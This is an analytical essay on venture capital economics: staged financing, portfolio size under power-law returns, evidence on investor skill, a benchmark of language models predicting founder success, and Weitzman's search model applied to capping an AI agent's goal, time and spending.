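
Staging makes the usual loss much smaller, but the largest possible loss is still $10 million.

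Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, explain that the value of a test depends on its cost and on how much it reveals. If projects had a 5% chance of success whether they passed or not, the investor would have spent $1 million on the test and still faced a bad bet, $9 million for an average payoff of $7.5 million. In the paper's example, a project costs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion. If one project in ten passes a test, and passing raises the chance of success to 10%, an investor could spend up to $8.9 million on the test, in addition to the project's cost, without losing money on average.

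These examples assume that the investor knows the odds. Kerr and colleagues stress that real investors don't, which makes investing in a startup different from betting on roulette.

### Limited liability and a small first investment

A fund can lose no more than it invests in a company because of limited liability, the legal rule that shareholders don't have to pay the company's debts. The rule doesn't limit how much the fund invests, and it doesn't protect outsiders whom the company harms.

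Many venture investors also buy convertible preferred stock, which lets them choose between getting their money back first and taking an ordinary share of the proceeds. Suppose an investor paid $10 million for 40% of a company. If the company sells for $12 million, the investor would receive $4.8 million with ordinary shares, but gets back the full $10 million with preferred stock, leaving $2 million for everyone else. If the company sells for $150 million, the investor converts to ordinary shares and receives $60 million. Preferred stock therefore reduces the loss in a poor sale without limiting the gain in a good one, though the investor still loses the full $10 million if the company is worthless.

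Investors also limit their losses by starting small. *Venture Capital as Portfolios of Compound Options* (Hillenbrand and Stafford, 2025) examined 38,796 US startups that first raised venture money between 1981 and 2016. In 2020 dollars, the median first round was $4.5 million, the second $8.8 million and the third $12.5 million. The median startup that went public had raised three rounds, compared with one for those that investors wrote off, so most failures had received only the first and smallest round.

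These figures are less certain than they look, because nearly all of the write-offs are startups for which the database records no exit. A startup that fails early also has no time to raise more money, whatever its investors intended. A small first investment limits only what investors can lose before they learn anything, and a startup that passes several tests and then fails can cost them far more.

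### Milestones and the right to stop

Each funding round should ideally pay for the answer to one important question, such as whether the technology works or whether people will buy the product. A milestone is the point at which investors expect that answer. For a website, the test might be a basic version with a tenth of the planned features. The nuclear startup TerraPower would once have had to spend several billion dollars building a power plant to test its design, but its engineers can now simulate the reactor on supercomputers first. This limits how much money investors risk before they have an answer, without changing TerraPower's goal of building reactors.

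A milestone saves money only if investors are willing to stop funding a company that misses it. Large companies often find it harder to end projects, partly because managers worry about their careers and partly because the company can always find a little more money. Venture firms often bring in a new investor at each round so that someone from outside judges the company too. They can also negotiate control rights, which let them replace the chief executive or push for a change of plan between rounds.

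Kerr and colleagues compared US companies that received venture money between 1986 and 1997 with others that started in the same industry and year with the same number of employees. By 2007, 75% of the venture-backed companies had closed, compared with 66% of the others. But the surviving venture-backed companies employed 3.6 times as many people as all the venture-backed companies had at the start, while the survivors in the other group employed only two-thirds as many as that whole group had at the start. We would expect this if investors closed weak companies and expanded strong ones, but they may also have chosen better companies to begin with.

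The right to stop funding a company limits future spending but cannot recover money already spent. It doesn't restrain founders' ambition and may encourage it. Venture investors sometimes close an underperforming company because it is unlikely to produce a very high return, so founders have little reason to aim for a modest success.

This seems to conflict with the finding that scientists produced more breakthroughs when the Howard Hughes Medical Institute tolerated early failure. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out that tolerance also affects which projects an investor starts. An investor who promised to fund the $10 million project whatever the test showed would again lose $2.5 million on average, so would never start it. They therefore expect investors who tolerate failure to choose safer projects. Both claims could be true, because the Hughes study measured what scientists did once they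 had the money. The institute is also a charity and doesn't need a financial return.

### Investing more, and the fund's end date

Each new funding round creates more shares, so an investor who starts small could end up with only a small share of a very successful company. Early investors therefore often negotiate the right to buy shares in later rounds. According to Kerr and colleagues, venture firms aim to make money by starting small and then investing increasingly large amounts in the companies with good early results.

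This right to invest more does not limit losses, since using it raises the amount at stake. It is also worth less than it first appears, because good news raises the price. In the worked example, a project that passes the test is worth $28.5 million before anyone pays the remaining $9 million. An investor who pays that $9 million at a fair price gets 24% of a project worth $37.5 million on average, so the investor only breaks even. The whole expected gain goes to the founders and whoever paid for the test. Investing more is profitable only if the price is too low, perhaps because existing investors know the company better than outsiders do.

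The last limit is the fund's end date, which restricts how long managers can tie up investors' money, though the company can continue under new owners. Most successes fit within the usual ten years. In Hillenbrand and Stafford's data, startups that went public took a median of 4.2 years from their first round, and those that sold for at least five times the amount of that round took a median of 5.5 years. But a fund that invests in its fifth year has only about five years left, so slow projects are a poor fit. Managers also need to show results before they can raise their next fund, which gives them a reason to take companies public too early, according to research by Gompers that Kerr and colleagues cite.

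### What happened when tests became cheaper

Before 2006, founders of a web startup had to buy enough servers for customers who might never come. That year Amazon began to rent out storage and computing power in small amounts. This mainly let startups put off large purchases until they knew whether anyone wanted the product. Renting costs more per unit than owning, and the file-storage company Dropbox eventually moved to its own machines.

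Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, treated the arrival of Amazon's cloud service as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some groups much more than others. Using data on 8,961 US startups, they compared industries that could use the service, such as software and online consumer services, with industries that gained little from it, such as drugs and semiconductors. They measured how much each group changed between 2002–2005 and 2006–2010, and attributed the difference between the two groups' changes to cloud computing. This assumes that the groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

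First rounds in the cloud industries became 15% to 27% smaller relative to first rounds in other industries. Among startups that survived at least three years, the difference in total money raised had disappeared by the third year. We would expect this if cloud computing made it cheaper to run the first test but not to build the whole company.

The number of startups that received a first investment rose from about 375 a year to more than 700 in the cloud industries, and from about 350 to 450 in the others. Ewens and colleagues describe the new approach as "spray and pray", in which investors make many small first investments, provide little oversight and abandon most of the companies. Here are their estimates of how the cloud industries changed relative to the others:

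| Outcome | All investors | Investors already active before 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of further funding or an exit | −2 points, not distinguishable from zero | −5 points |
| Chance of failure | +1 point, not distinguishable from zero | +5 points |
| Chance that the investor took a board seat | −3 points, not distinguishable from zero | −5 to −6 points |

The study therefore gives strong evidence that investors made more and smaller first investments. The evidence that they also supervised companies less and dropped more of them is weaker, because it comes only from established investors. Even for them, a fall of five percentage points is modest compared with the 57% of all startups that got further funding or an exit.

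More failures could mean that investors were backing worse companies or longer shots. In the worked example, the $1 million test is worth paying for only if the chance of passing is at least 3.5%, because 3.5% of $28.5 million is about $1 million. Halving the cost of the test halves that minimum chance, but it also makes projects with a smaller prize worth funding.

To tell these apart, Ewens and colleagues measured how much valuations rose between the first and second rounds. A startup that passes a test it had only a 10% chance of passing should rise in value twice as much as one that had a 20% chance. The increase was about 20% larger in the cloud industries, which suggests that startups there had lower odds of success. Their founders were also younger and less likely to have started a company before. However, the researchers knew both valuations for only 1,066 startups.

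### What staged financing misses

The first drawback is that investors drop some ventures that would have succeeded. Suppose the $1 million test is less accurate, so that projects that pass have a 10% chance of success and those that fail still have a 3.75% chance. The overall chance is 5%, as before. The investor should stop after a failed test, because 3.75% of $150 million is only $5.6 million and the project still needs $9 million. Continuing only after a pass is the right decision every time and earns an average of $0.2 million per project, but it means dropping three-fifths of the projects that would have succeeded.

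A company that one investor drops can look for another, but there may not be many to ask. Kerr and colleagues report that the United States had only 462 active venture firms in 2010.

Projects may never get started if each stage reveals little about whether they will work. A new way of producing renewable energy often has to work at full scale before anyone knows whether it is affordable, so a small first investment reveals little. Venture investors put a lot of money into biofuel and solar startups for a short time, then largely turned to energy software and efficiency. Biotech is also slow and expensive, but if a startup's early experiments raise a drug's chance of success from 0.1% to 5%, a large drug company may buy it and pay for the remaining trials. The market for partly tested projects is much less developed in clean energy.

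Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that when tests become cheaper in one field, investors move money there from fields where tests are still expensive, regardless of what society needs most. The cloud-computing study supports only part of this argument. After 2006, industries that gained little from the cloud received a smaller share of first investments but more of them in total, and Ewens and colleagues found no sign that these industries lost funding to those that gained more.

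A company that is doing well can also run out of money. If a project that passes the original test has only a 50% chance of finding the remaining $9 million, its average gain falls from $4.7 million to $1.85 million. With the less accurate test, the investor loses money on average unless the chance of refinancing is above 83%. Providing all $10 million at the start would remove this risk, but the investor would give up the right to stop funding the project.

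Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf expect investors to back more unusual ideas during booms because they are confident then that someone will fund the next round. Their earlier study looked at startups that first raised venture money between 1984 and 2004. Startups funded in booms failed more often, but those that went public had higher valuations and more highly cited patents than those that went public after being funded in quieter periods. Lower investor standards alone would explain the failures but not the larger successes.

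### Whether AI tools make first tests cheaper

Early evidence suggests that AI tools are changing venture investment in the same direction as cloud computing did. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) finds that venture investors moved towards smaller and more frequent investments after ChatGPT's release. Venture firms that concentrate on the most affected industries made their first rounds about 12% smaller and made about 8% more investments, according to *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, an article from UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school of two of the researchers.

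Other studies cover new companies more broadly, including many that never raise venture money. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) finds 20% more startup formation in industries more exposed to generative AI, with smaller companies on average. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) finds that new firms in AI-exposed regions had fewer shareholders after ChatGPT, and interprets this as a sign that founders needed less money. It could also mean that they needed fewer partners. *Leaner Startups, More Founders* (Bowen, 2026) uses payroll data from the software company Gusto and finds that businesses started in AI-enabled industries in 2024 had about 6% fewer employees after a year than those started in 2023. Comparing only two years can't rule out other causes, such as a weaker economy.

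None of these studies measures the cost of a test directly, and a cheaper test may be less informative. If almost anyone can build a working app in a few days, an investor learns little from the app about whether customers will pay for it. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) finds that the growth in new ventures came mainly from people starting companies alone, while the best outcomes remained concentrated among teams. The number of high-quality ventures did not rise in proportion to the total. This could mean that AI mostly helps weaker ventures start, but a few long shots among them may need more time to succeed.

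Companies that develop their own AI systems can need enormous sums. *Do AI-enabled companies need fewer people?* (2026) reports that startups worldwide raised a record $189 billion in February 2026, 83% of which went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo. AI may therefore lower the cost of testing a simple software product but not the cost of competing with the leading AI developers.

Falling startup costs could also weaken staged financing. Tidswell-Norrish of the investment firm OPUS told Fortune (2025) that founders will probably raise enough in a single round to reach profitability. Investors would then have no later round to refuse and fewer chances to put more money into a success. This is only a forecast so far. In a 2026 report from altshare, which provides share-management services to startups, investors were asking for clearer milestones before they committed money, according to Calcalist.

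## How many bets to make, and whether anyone can pick the winners

Staged financing limits what an investor loses on each failure, but investors also have to decide how many startups to back. Peter Thiel advises choosing only seven or eight companies, each of which could return 10x. Dave McClure, who co-founded the investment firm 500 Startups, recommends a hundred or more. Othman (2019), in *Startup Growth and Venture Returns*, argued that seed investors, who back startups at the earliest stage, should invest in every credible deal. All three think a few huge winners make most of the money, but they disagree about how well anyone can identify those winners in advance.

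### What a larger portfolio changes

Suppose that one startup in 50 returns 100x and all the others return 0.5x, so the average is about 2.5x. An investor who picks at random can expect that average with any number of companies, but a small portfolio will probably contain no winner:

| Companies in the portfolio | Average return | Chance of having no winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5x | 82% |
| 25 | 2.5x | 60% |
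| 50 | 2.5x | 36% |
| 100 | 2.5x | 13% |

An investor without a winner loses half the money. Adding companies makes that less likely, but it doesn't raise the average.

Suppose an investor picks well enough to double the chance of a winner to one in 25. Ten companies then return about 4.5x on average, compared with the market's 2.5x. But two times out of three, the ten still include no winner, and the investor does worse than someone who bought a little of everything. So even for a skilled investor, whether Thiel's advice is right can depend on whether they care only about the average return or also need to avoid a bad decade.

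The same gap between typical and average results appears in Othman's AngelList simulation. Before fees, the whole market beat about two-thirds of random ten-company portfolios. It beat 74% after Othman subtracted typical fund fees from the small portfolios and AngelList's own fees from the market portfolio. The ten-company portfolios most often made a small profit, while the best of 50,000 usually returned around 19x. Othman got similar results when he replaced the profitable investments with random draws from a power law, which suggests that the skew explains the gap.

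The managers in this simulation pick at random, so it can't show how many real managers beat the market. It also gives little support to very large funds that charge the usual fees, because with more than 100 investments, results varied so little that management fees kept the simulated funds consistently below the market.

### What happened to real portfolios

*How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns* (Koh and Othman, 2020) looked at 10,665 real portfolios on AngelList. It grouped investors by the number of companies they had backed, directly or through small funds, and compared the groups' annual returns. Each additional company was associated with a median return 0.09 percentage points higher and an average return 0.069 points higher. At that rate, the typical investor with 100 companies would earn almost 9 points a year more than the typical investor with one.

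| Number of companies | Median annual return at or below this number | Median annual return above it | Share of investors at or below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0% | 9.1% | 61% |
| 25 | 2.0% | 11.1% | 81% |
| 100 | 4.1% | 11.5% | 93% |

Almost 90% of investors with at least 90 companies were in profit, compared with less than half of those with three or fewer. Many of these profits were still estimates.

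Portfolio size explained 23% of the variation in the groups' median returns and 18% in their average returns. It would explain much less of the variation in individual investors' returns, because taking a median or an average for each group removes most of the luck.

Koh and Othman acknowledge that better investors may simply make more investments. They may have more money, hear about more startups and choose better ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show how an investor with five companies would have done with 50. AngelList also had a commercial interest in the result because it sold a fund that spread money across many startups, the kind of fund Koh and Othman recommend.

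### The argument from an infinite average

In 2019 Othman made the stronger claim that making more seed investments raises the average return itself. If investors pick at random, this can happen only when the mean return is infinite. He argued that it is infinite for seed investments because startups grow fastest in their first years and seed investors hold their shares longest, so the winners compound at high rates for a long time.

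The formula for the largest of n draws shows how the argument works. The largest return is typically about n^(1/k) times the minimum. Dividing by n gives what it adds to the portfolio's average return, which is n^(1/k − 1). If the minimum is 1x, the amounts are:

| Successful investments | Added by the largest at k = 0.9 | Added by the largest at k = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3x | 0.59x |
| 100 | 1.7x | 0.35x |
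| 1,000 | 2.2x | 0.20x |

At k = 0.9, the largest winner grows faster than the portfolio, so larger portfolios typically earn higher average returns. The improvement is slow, since making a hundred times as many investments raises the largest winner's contribution to the average by only about two-thirds. At k = 1.3, the largest winner grows more slowly than the portfolio, and the average return settles toward a fixed value.

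Making more investments improves only the typical result, because in theory the expected return on a single investment is already infinite. Real returns have a ceiling, so the expected return is finite, and it is the same for one random investment as for a thousand.

In the Kauffman Fellows interview *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019), Othman argued that unless investors can identify winners perfectly, they will eventually miss one so large that they would have done better to buy everything. Missing the best deal of a late funding round might mean forgoing a 5x return, while missing the best seed deal might mean forgoing 5,000x. In his simulations of ten-year periods, buying everything beat 90% to 95% of investors who picked deals, even when those investors had some skill. However, the example of the investor who doubles the odds shows that a skilled picker can lose to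 the market most of the time even when the mean is finite.

The evidence for an infinite mean is weak. The 2019 result came from a theoretical growth model that Othman fitted to AngelList data. Six months later, he fitted AngelList returns directly and found a tail index of about 1.3, which implies a finite mean, although those data also included some later rounds.

Koh and Othman argue that the rise in average returns with portfolio size also points to an infinite mean. But they averaged annual returns, which rise with diversification even when the mean multiple is finite. Suppose one startup returns nothing after five years and another returns 4x. Two investors who each own one of them earn −100% and 32% a year, an average of −34%. An investor who splits their money evenly between both gets back 2x, or about 15% a year, even though the average multiple is 2x in both cases.

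### Which deals are credible

Even if seed returns had an infinite mean, investors would still need to know which deals are good enough to include. The 2019 report defined credible deals by the past winners on AngelList, and Othman admitted in the interview that this doesn't help anyone choose new ones. He suggested asking whether some achievable version of the company could raise money from a venture firm in the next round. That is hard to answer for a seed startup, which may be two people with a slide deck and six months of part-time work.

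Othman (2025), in *Are “Consensus” Seed Rounds Better?*, describes a limit to the argument. As startup quality declines, share prices fall, but the likely size of a success falls faster. Below what he calls the credible deal threshold, even the winners' returns no longer follow a power law with an infinite mean, so making more investments no longer raises the average return. In September 2026 AngelList published another piece by Othman, *The Impossibility of “Indexing” Seed*, whose title contrasts with his 2019 advice to invest in every credible deal.

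An investor who follows the 2019 advice therefore still has to pick, but only well enough to reject investments with no chance of a very large return. Similarly, a company that used AI agents to make thousands of cheap attempts at an invention would benefit from the extra attempts only if each had some chance of a very large result.

### Evidence on skill

Investors can show skill by putting more money into the companies that turn out best. In *The Truth About Check Sizing*, Othman (2025) tested whether managers do this, using more than 15,000 seed investments made through AngelList up to 2022. He kept each manager's companies the same but shuffled the amounts invested in them 1,000 times, then checked how often the real amounts did better than the shuffled ones.

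He compared results before and after the start of 2020 for the 56 managers with enough investments in both periods. The correlation was −0.12, so managers who had sized their investments well in the first period did no better in the second. Only three managers beat 60% of their shuffled portfolios in both periods, while chance alone would produce about nine. This is good evidence that few seed managers have a lasting skill in sizing, but they could still be good at choosing which companies to back.

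If investors as a group could recognise future winners, the most expensive seed rounds should produce more of them. Othman's study of seed valuations ranked more than 6,000 financings from 2015 to 2021 by price within each year and divided them into tenths. By November 2025, 42% of the most expensive tenth had risen in value by at least 10%, compared with 29% of the cheapest. But the share that returned at least 10x showed no clear trend with price. On that measure, the most expensive tenth ranked fifth of the ten groups and the cheapest ranked sixth.

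Othman concludes that founders with strong records or early sales get a higher price, which removes most of the advantage for investors. But the data can't rule out a modest link. Each tenth contained only about 600 financings. If 3% returned 10x, that would be 18 companies, few enough for luck to change the order of the tenths.

A more direct test compares real portfolios with random ones. Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026), in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, used funding records for 26,522 startups and 8,249 investors. Their method had three steps:

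1. They replaced each company in an investor's portfolio with a random one that had raised money in the same year, industry and region.
2. They repeated this 1,000 times for every investor, which gave the range of results that random picking would produce.
3. They compared the real portfolios with the random ones, including the best real portfolio with the best that they would expect from chance.

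Real portfolios were no more likely than random ones to achieve high multiples, and even the top investors did not beat the best results expected from chance. The only detectable difference was that real portfolios were about two percentage points less likely to have no company raise another round.

The test has a serious weakness, because Knicker and colleagues had no data on what investors earned. They divided the amount a startup raised in its next round by the amount it raised in the current one, counting the result as zero if no new round came within three years. A company that raises the same amount at three times the valuation therefore counts as 1x, and one that eventually returns 1,000x may count as 3x. The random portfolios also contain only companies that some venture investor chose to fund. The result therefore suggests that investors differ little in how well they pick among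 funded startups, but it doesn't show that venture investors as a group choose no better than chance from all the startups that seek funding.

### Why success is so concentrated

*Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) appears to show the opposite. The paper covers the careers of more than 100,000 people at US venture firms, about 37,000 of whom worked on investments. Only 38% of those with at least one recorded investment ever had a success, defined as a stock market listing, a valuation of at least $1 billion or a sale for at least five times the money the company had raised. By the paper's estimate, the top 5% of investors made about 90% of all net profits, and the top 1%, about 120 people, made 57%.

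Those shares alone don't prove skill. In the example with one winner in 50, the 18% of ten-company portfolios that contain a winner make all the profits, even though everyone picks at random. Measuring shares of net profit also makes profits look more concentrated than they are, because other investors' losses reduce the total.

A better test is whether an investor's past success predicts later success. An investment was 1.8 percentage points more likely to succeed if the investor had already had one success through a different fund, and 6.7 points more likely after five or more. The second difference is large, since the average success rate was about 14%. These figures control for the year, industry, location and stage of each investment. People who had founded or run a successful startup had about 35% more successful investments than average over their careers, while former heads of failed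 startups had 24% fewer.

Other studies that Jackson and Strebulaev cite also find persistence. Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf found that the identity of the investor on a startup's board explains about 12% of the variation in whether the startup goes public, far more than the identity of the investor's firm. Harris and his co-authors found that venture firms with one fund in the top quarter tend to have later funds there too.

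Success can persist across a large group of investors even when each investor's portfolio looks random. If an investor's true success rate were 21% instead of the average 14%, it would take roughly 110 investments before the expected difference was twice the typical error from chance, and few people make that many. Detecting a similar advantage in picking 100x returns would take far longer because they are much rarer. Someone who chooses a fund manager because of one great investment is therefore mostly rewarding luck, even if some managers really are better.

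### Skill or access

A successful record can also reflect access to promising startups. Their founders often have more offers of money than they need, and they may prefer investors who are already famous. A famous investor can then keep doing well without being better than others at judging companies.

The amounts that managers invest point to this explanation. In Othman's data, investments less than half a manager's usual size had average multiples 17% higher than normal-sized investments, while those more than twice the usual size did only 1% better than normal. Managers told Othman that they mostly made small investments because demand from other investors left no room for larger ones. A manager may be able to make an unusually large investment partly because others have turned the company down.

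Jackson and Strebulaev tested the effect of fame using the Midas List, *Forbes* magazine's annual ranking of 100 top venture investors. They rebuilt the ranking method as well as they could, then compared investors who had just made the list with investors who had just missed it. The two groups should have had nearly the same ability. Over the next few years, those on the list each made about 0.13 more successful investments than those who had missed it, an increase of about 10%.

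Being on a list is unlikely to make someone a better judge of startups, and the investors' existing companies did no better afterwards. The gain therefore probably came from getting into better deals, rather than from choosing better or helping companies more. But the extra successes were mainly companies that went public or reached high valuations, and sales at high multiples did not increase. If the newly famous investors paid high prices for these shares, their access may have raised their prestige more than their profits.

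Early luck can turn into lasting success. Suppose two investors have the same ability, but one happens to back a future giant in her first year. Better founders then approach her, so her later results really are better, and anyone who studied her record would probably credit her skill. Jackson and Strebulaev cite research by Nanda, Samila and Sorenson that links venture investors' access to good startups with their initial success. Unequal access may also help explain why women in their data had 37% fewer successful investments than average. The researchers also suggest that male colleagues may have received credit for some of the women's deals.

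Access matters less for a company that runs its own AI agents, because it can continue any attempt without competing for a share in it. But it still has to recognise which attempts are the most promising.

### Bets that succeed or fail together

A portfolio of many bets is less safe than it looks if they depend on the same things. Suppose an investor backs 100 startups, each with a 5% chance of success. If they are independent, the number of successes will probably be close to five. Now suppose instead that the chance is 9% in a good market and 1% in a bad one, with either market equally likely. The average is still five, but the results are much more spread out:

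| Number of successes | Independent startups | Startups in the same market |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 18% |
| 1–2 | 11% | 28% |
| 3–7 | 75% | 19% |
| 8–9 | 10% | 14% |
| 10 or more | 3% | 21% |

Very good and very bad results both become much more likely. A fund that happened to be in a good market would look brilliant, even if it had chosen its companies no better than anyone else. Backing 1,000 startups wouldn't remove the risk, because the investor would get about 90 successes in a good market and 10 in a bad one. This matters to venture investors now because AI companies received about two-thirds of US venture money in 2025.

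Liang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Picking Winners*, used data on 9,255 venture deals to model how correlation between deals affects the number of successes. In their simulations, correlation barely changed the average, but made modest numbers of successes less likely and very large numbers much more likely. The paper suggests that some extraordinary venture funds may owe their results partly to correlated bets instead of better companies.

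Liang and colleagues' estimate of how strongly real deals are correlated is much less convincing. Among founders who had started a company before, 32.5% of deals succeeded. Without any correlation, two deals picked at random from this group would both succeed about 10.5% of the time, close to the 9.9% observed in the sampled pairs. But the model assigned these deals artificial success probabilities that averaged only 17.3%, which implies that both would succeed about 3% of the time without correlation, and the gap between 3% and 9.9% was counted as correlation. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends on these probabilities. The general effect follows from arithmetic, but its size in venture capital remains unknown.

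Very skewed returns limit the benefit of diversification even when bets are independent. When returns on successful investments have k = 1.3, the best investment typically provides about 13% of the total return in a portfolio of 100 and about 7% in a portfolio of 1,000. When k is below 1, the best investment's share doesn't shrink towards zero as the portfolio grows. At k = 0.87, the estimate for the most valuable German patents, the total value averages only about eight times that of the largest patent, even in a very large portfolio.

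This helps explain why Scherer and Harhoff doubted that even a large portfolio of inventions could remove the risk. One result can decide whether the whole portfolio does well, and each added invention is another chance of an even larger result. A long run of disappointing years can therefore be normal even for a worthwhile government or company research programme.

### Language models as investors

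Since human investors find it so hard to pick winners, some researchers have tested AI systems. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine language models could predict which founders would succeed, using anonymous descriptions of 9,000 founders, mostly from US startups that began between 2010 and 2018. The descriptions covered education, earlier jobs and previous companies, but nothing that happened after the founder started the company. Founders counted as successful if their company sold or went public at a value above $500 million, or raised more than that amount.

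Precision is the share of a model's picks that succeeded, and recall is the share of all successful founders that it picked. Models that picked very few founders had high precision, while models that picked many found more of the winners, but most of their picks failed.

These scores depend heavily on the base rate, the share of founders who succeed in the whole group. It was 9% in the benchmark but is only about 1.9% among real startups at this stage. For GPT-4o, the model with the best combined score, the difference works out as follows:

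1. Among 1,000 founders in the benchmark, 90 succeed. The model picks about 15 of them, along with about 36 who fail, so 29% of its picks are right.
2. Those 36 are 3.9% of the 910 founders who fail.
3. Among 1,000 real founders, only 19 succeed. At the same rates, the model would pick about three of them and about 38 who fail.
4. About 7% of its picks would then be right.

| Model | Precision in the benchmark | Recall | Estimated precision at the real base rate |
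|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59% | 3% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 4% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 16% | 7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 13% | 69% | 3% |

Chen and colleagues report that 5.6% of the earliest-stage investments by leading venture firms succeed by this standard, so GPT-4o would still be slightly ahead. DeepSeek-V3 looks far better, but it picked only about 42 of the 9,000 founders. It picked nobody in one part of the data, and its precision in the other parts ranged from 42% to 83%.

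The benchmark is probably easier than real investing. Under its definitions, a company that sold for $100 million counts as neither a success nor a failure, so the models never had to separate good companies from great ones. The comparison with venture firms is also uneven, because a firm can invest only in startups it hears about that accept its money. The benchmark also ignores share prices. A founder who has already sold a company for $500 million is an obvious choice, but Othman's findings suggest that investors already pay more for such a signal.

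The models' training data may also have contained some of the answers, because much of it was written after these startups had succeeded or failed. Chen and colleagues removed names, places and dates, then asked models to identify 300 of the successful founders. A model without web access identified 1.3%, and one that could search the web identified 15%. When the researchers hid only the founders' names, GPT-4o's precision rose from 29% to 46%. They attribute the rise mainly to the model recognising people.

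Removing identities doesn't completely remove hindsight. A model trained in 2024 may have learned from its training data which industries and career paths produced the big successes of the 2010s, even if it can't identify any founder. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. A fair test would have models choose among startups whose results nobody knows yet, but scoring it by the benchmark's own standard would take about eight years.

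## What it costs to limit an AI agent's stake, time or goal

Since even experienced investors struggle to pick winners, a company that uses AI agents to look for valuable discoveries will probably need many attempts, and it will want to limit each one. How much value the company loses by setting a limit depends mostly on how heavy the tail of the results is. This loss is simplest to calculate when every result is a draw from a power law with a minimum of 1 and the agent measures each result correctly.

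### A ceiling on the goal

Suppose an agent gets no credit for any part of a result above a ceiling c. The credit it loses on an average attempt is c^(1 − k)/(k − 1), which comes from adding up the chance of exceeding x for every x above c. Dividing this by the average result, k/(k − 1), gives the share of the value that no longer counts:

Share lost to a ceiling at c = c^(1 − k)/k

| Tail index k | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
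|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 53% | 33% | 21% |
| 1.3 | 39% | 19% | 10% |
| 1.7 | 12% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

Most estimates of k from the larger startup returns fall between 1.2 and 1.7, so a ceiling of 10 could remove anywhere from an eighth of the value to more than half.

An agent that gets no credit above 10 may still hand over a result worth 500, and the company can keep all of it. But this ceiling affects what the agent tries. At k = 1.3, an attempt is worth 4.3 on average to the company but only 2.7 to the agent. The agent would prefer a guaranteed 3, so it would pass up long shots that the company wants it to take.

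### Stopping at the first good result

A satisficer has a target but no ceiling, so the first result that meets the target may be far better than required. At k = 1.3, about one attempt in 20 returns more than 10x, so a satisficer with a 10x target needs about 20 tries and gets about 43x on average.

Someone who made 100 tries and kept the best would average about 136x, much more than a single satisficer, because they made more tries. The best of exactly 20 tries averages about 40x, slightly less than the satisficer gets from the same number of tries on average. If the company runs five satisficers separately, they will use about 100 tries between them, and the best of their five results will average about 139x. The company gets the benefit of a long search even though no single agent aims above 10x.

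This works only if each try is independent of the others. In drug research, an adequate compound may be the starting point for a much better one, and an agent that stops there never finds the better one. Running more satisficers wouldn't help if they all stopped at the same stage.

### How high to set the target

So far the tries have been free. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out when to stop if each try costs money. In his model, Pandora has several closed boxes, each with an unknown reward and its own opening cost. She can stop at any time and keep the best reward she has found.

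Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, which is the reward Pandora would need to have already to be indifferent between stopping and opening that box. She should open boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once her best reward exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

The rule can favor a long shot over a project that looks better in every way. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either of two technologies but will use only one:

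| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | 15 | 20 |
| Development time | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with a 20% chance, otherwise 0 |
| Value if it is the only option | 55.5 | 19.7 |

With interest at 10% per period, the company should still develop omega first. If omega succeeds, the company can stop, and if it fails, alpha is still available. This order is worth 56.3 on average, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. The low end of a box's distribution doesn't affect its reservation price, because Pandora can always fall back on something else. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains that, in a similar example, the result from the riskier box is more useful for deciding what to do next.

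When all the boxes are alike, Pandora needs only one target. She should continue as long as the average improvement from another try exceeds its cost. For a power law with a minimum of 1, this gives:

Best target = (cost × (k − 1))^(−1/(k − 1))

If each try costs 0.5, the best target is 2 at k = 2 and about 558 at k = 1.3. Here is how other targets would do at k = 1.3:

| Target | Average number of tries | Average result | Average search cost | Average gain |
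|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 43 | 10 | 33 |
| 100 | 398 | 433 | 199 | 234 |
| 558 | 3,718 | 2,416 | 1,859 | 558 |
| 1,000 | 7,943 | 4,333 | 3,972 | 362 |
| 2,000 | 19,559 | 8,667 | 9,779 | −1,113 |

The best searcher in this model is therefore a satisficer, which stops once it finds a result that meets its target. An agent that always kept searching for something better would eventually spend more than it could expect to gain. But a target of 10 would be too low, because the agent would miss most of the possible gain.

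The difficulty is that nobody knows k well enough to set the target. The next table keeps the cost at 0.5 and also shows the best target if no result can be worth more than 1,000:

| Tail index k | Best target with no maximum | Best target with a maximum of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100,000 | 187 |
| 1.3 | 558 | 73 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 13 |
| 1.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

If payoffs have no maximum, Pandora should never stop searching when k is 1 or below. When k is 1.3, halving the cost of a try raises her best target tenfold, so cheap AI agents would justify much longer searches.

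Weitzman lists several things his model leaves out, including deadlines, searching several boxes at once and abandoning a half-finished project. He also assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. A real searcher who is unsure of k would learn about it from the first results and should adjust the target.

### A limit on spending

An agent with a modest goal can still be expensive if its spending isn't capped, because a target doesn't limit what a search can cost. At k = 1.3, the search for a result of 558 costs 1,859 on average, and about one search in 20 would cost at least three times that.

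If the company allows the agent only 100 tries, at a total cost of 50, the average gain falls from 558 to about 87. At k = 2, the same limit has almost no effect on the average gain, because the best search takes only four tries on average.

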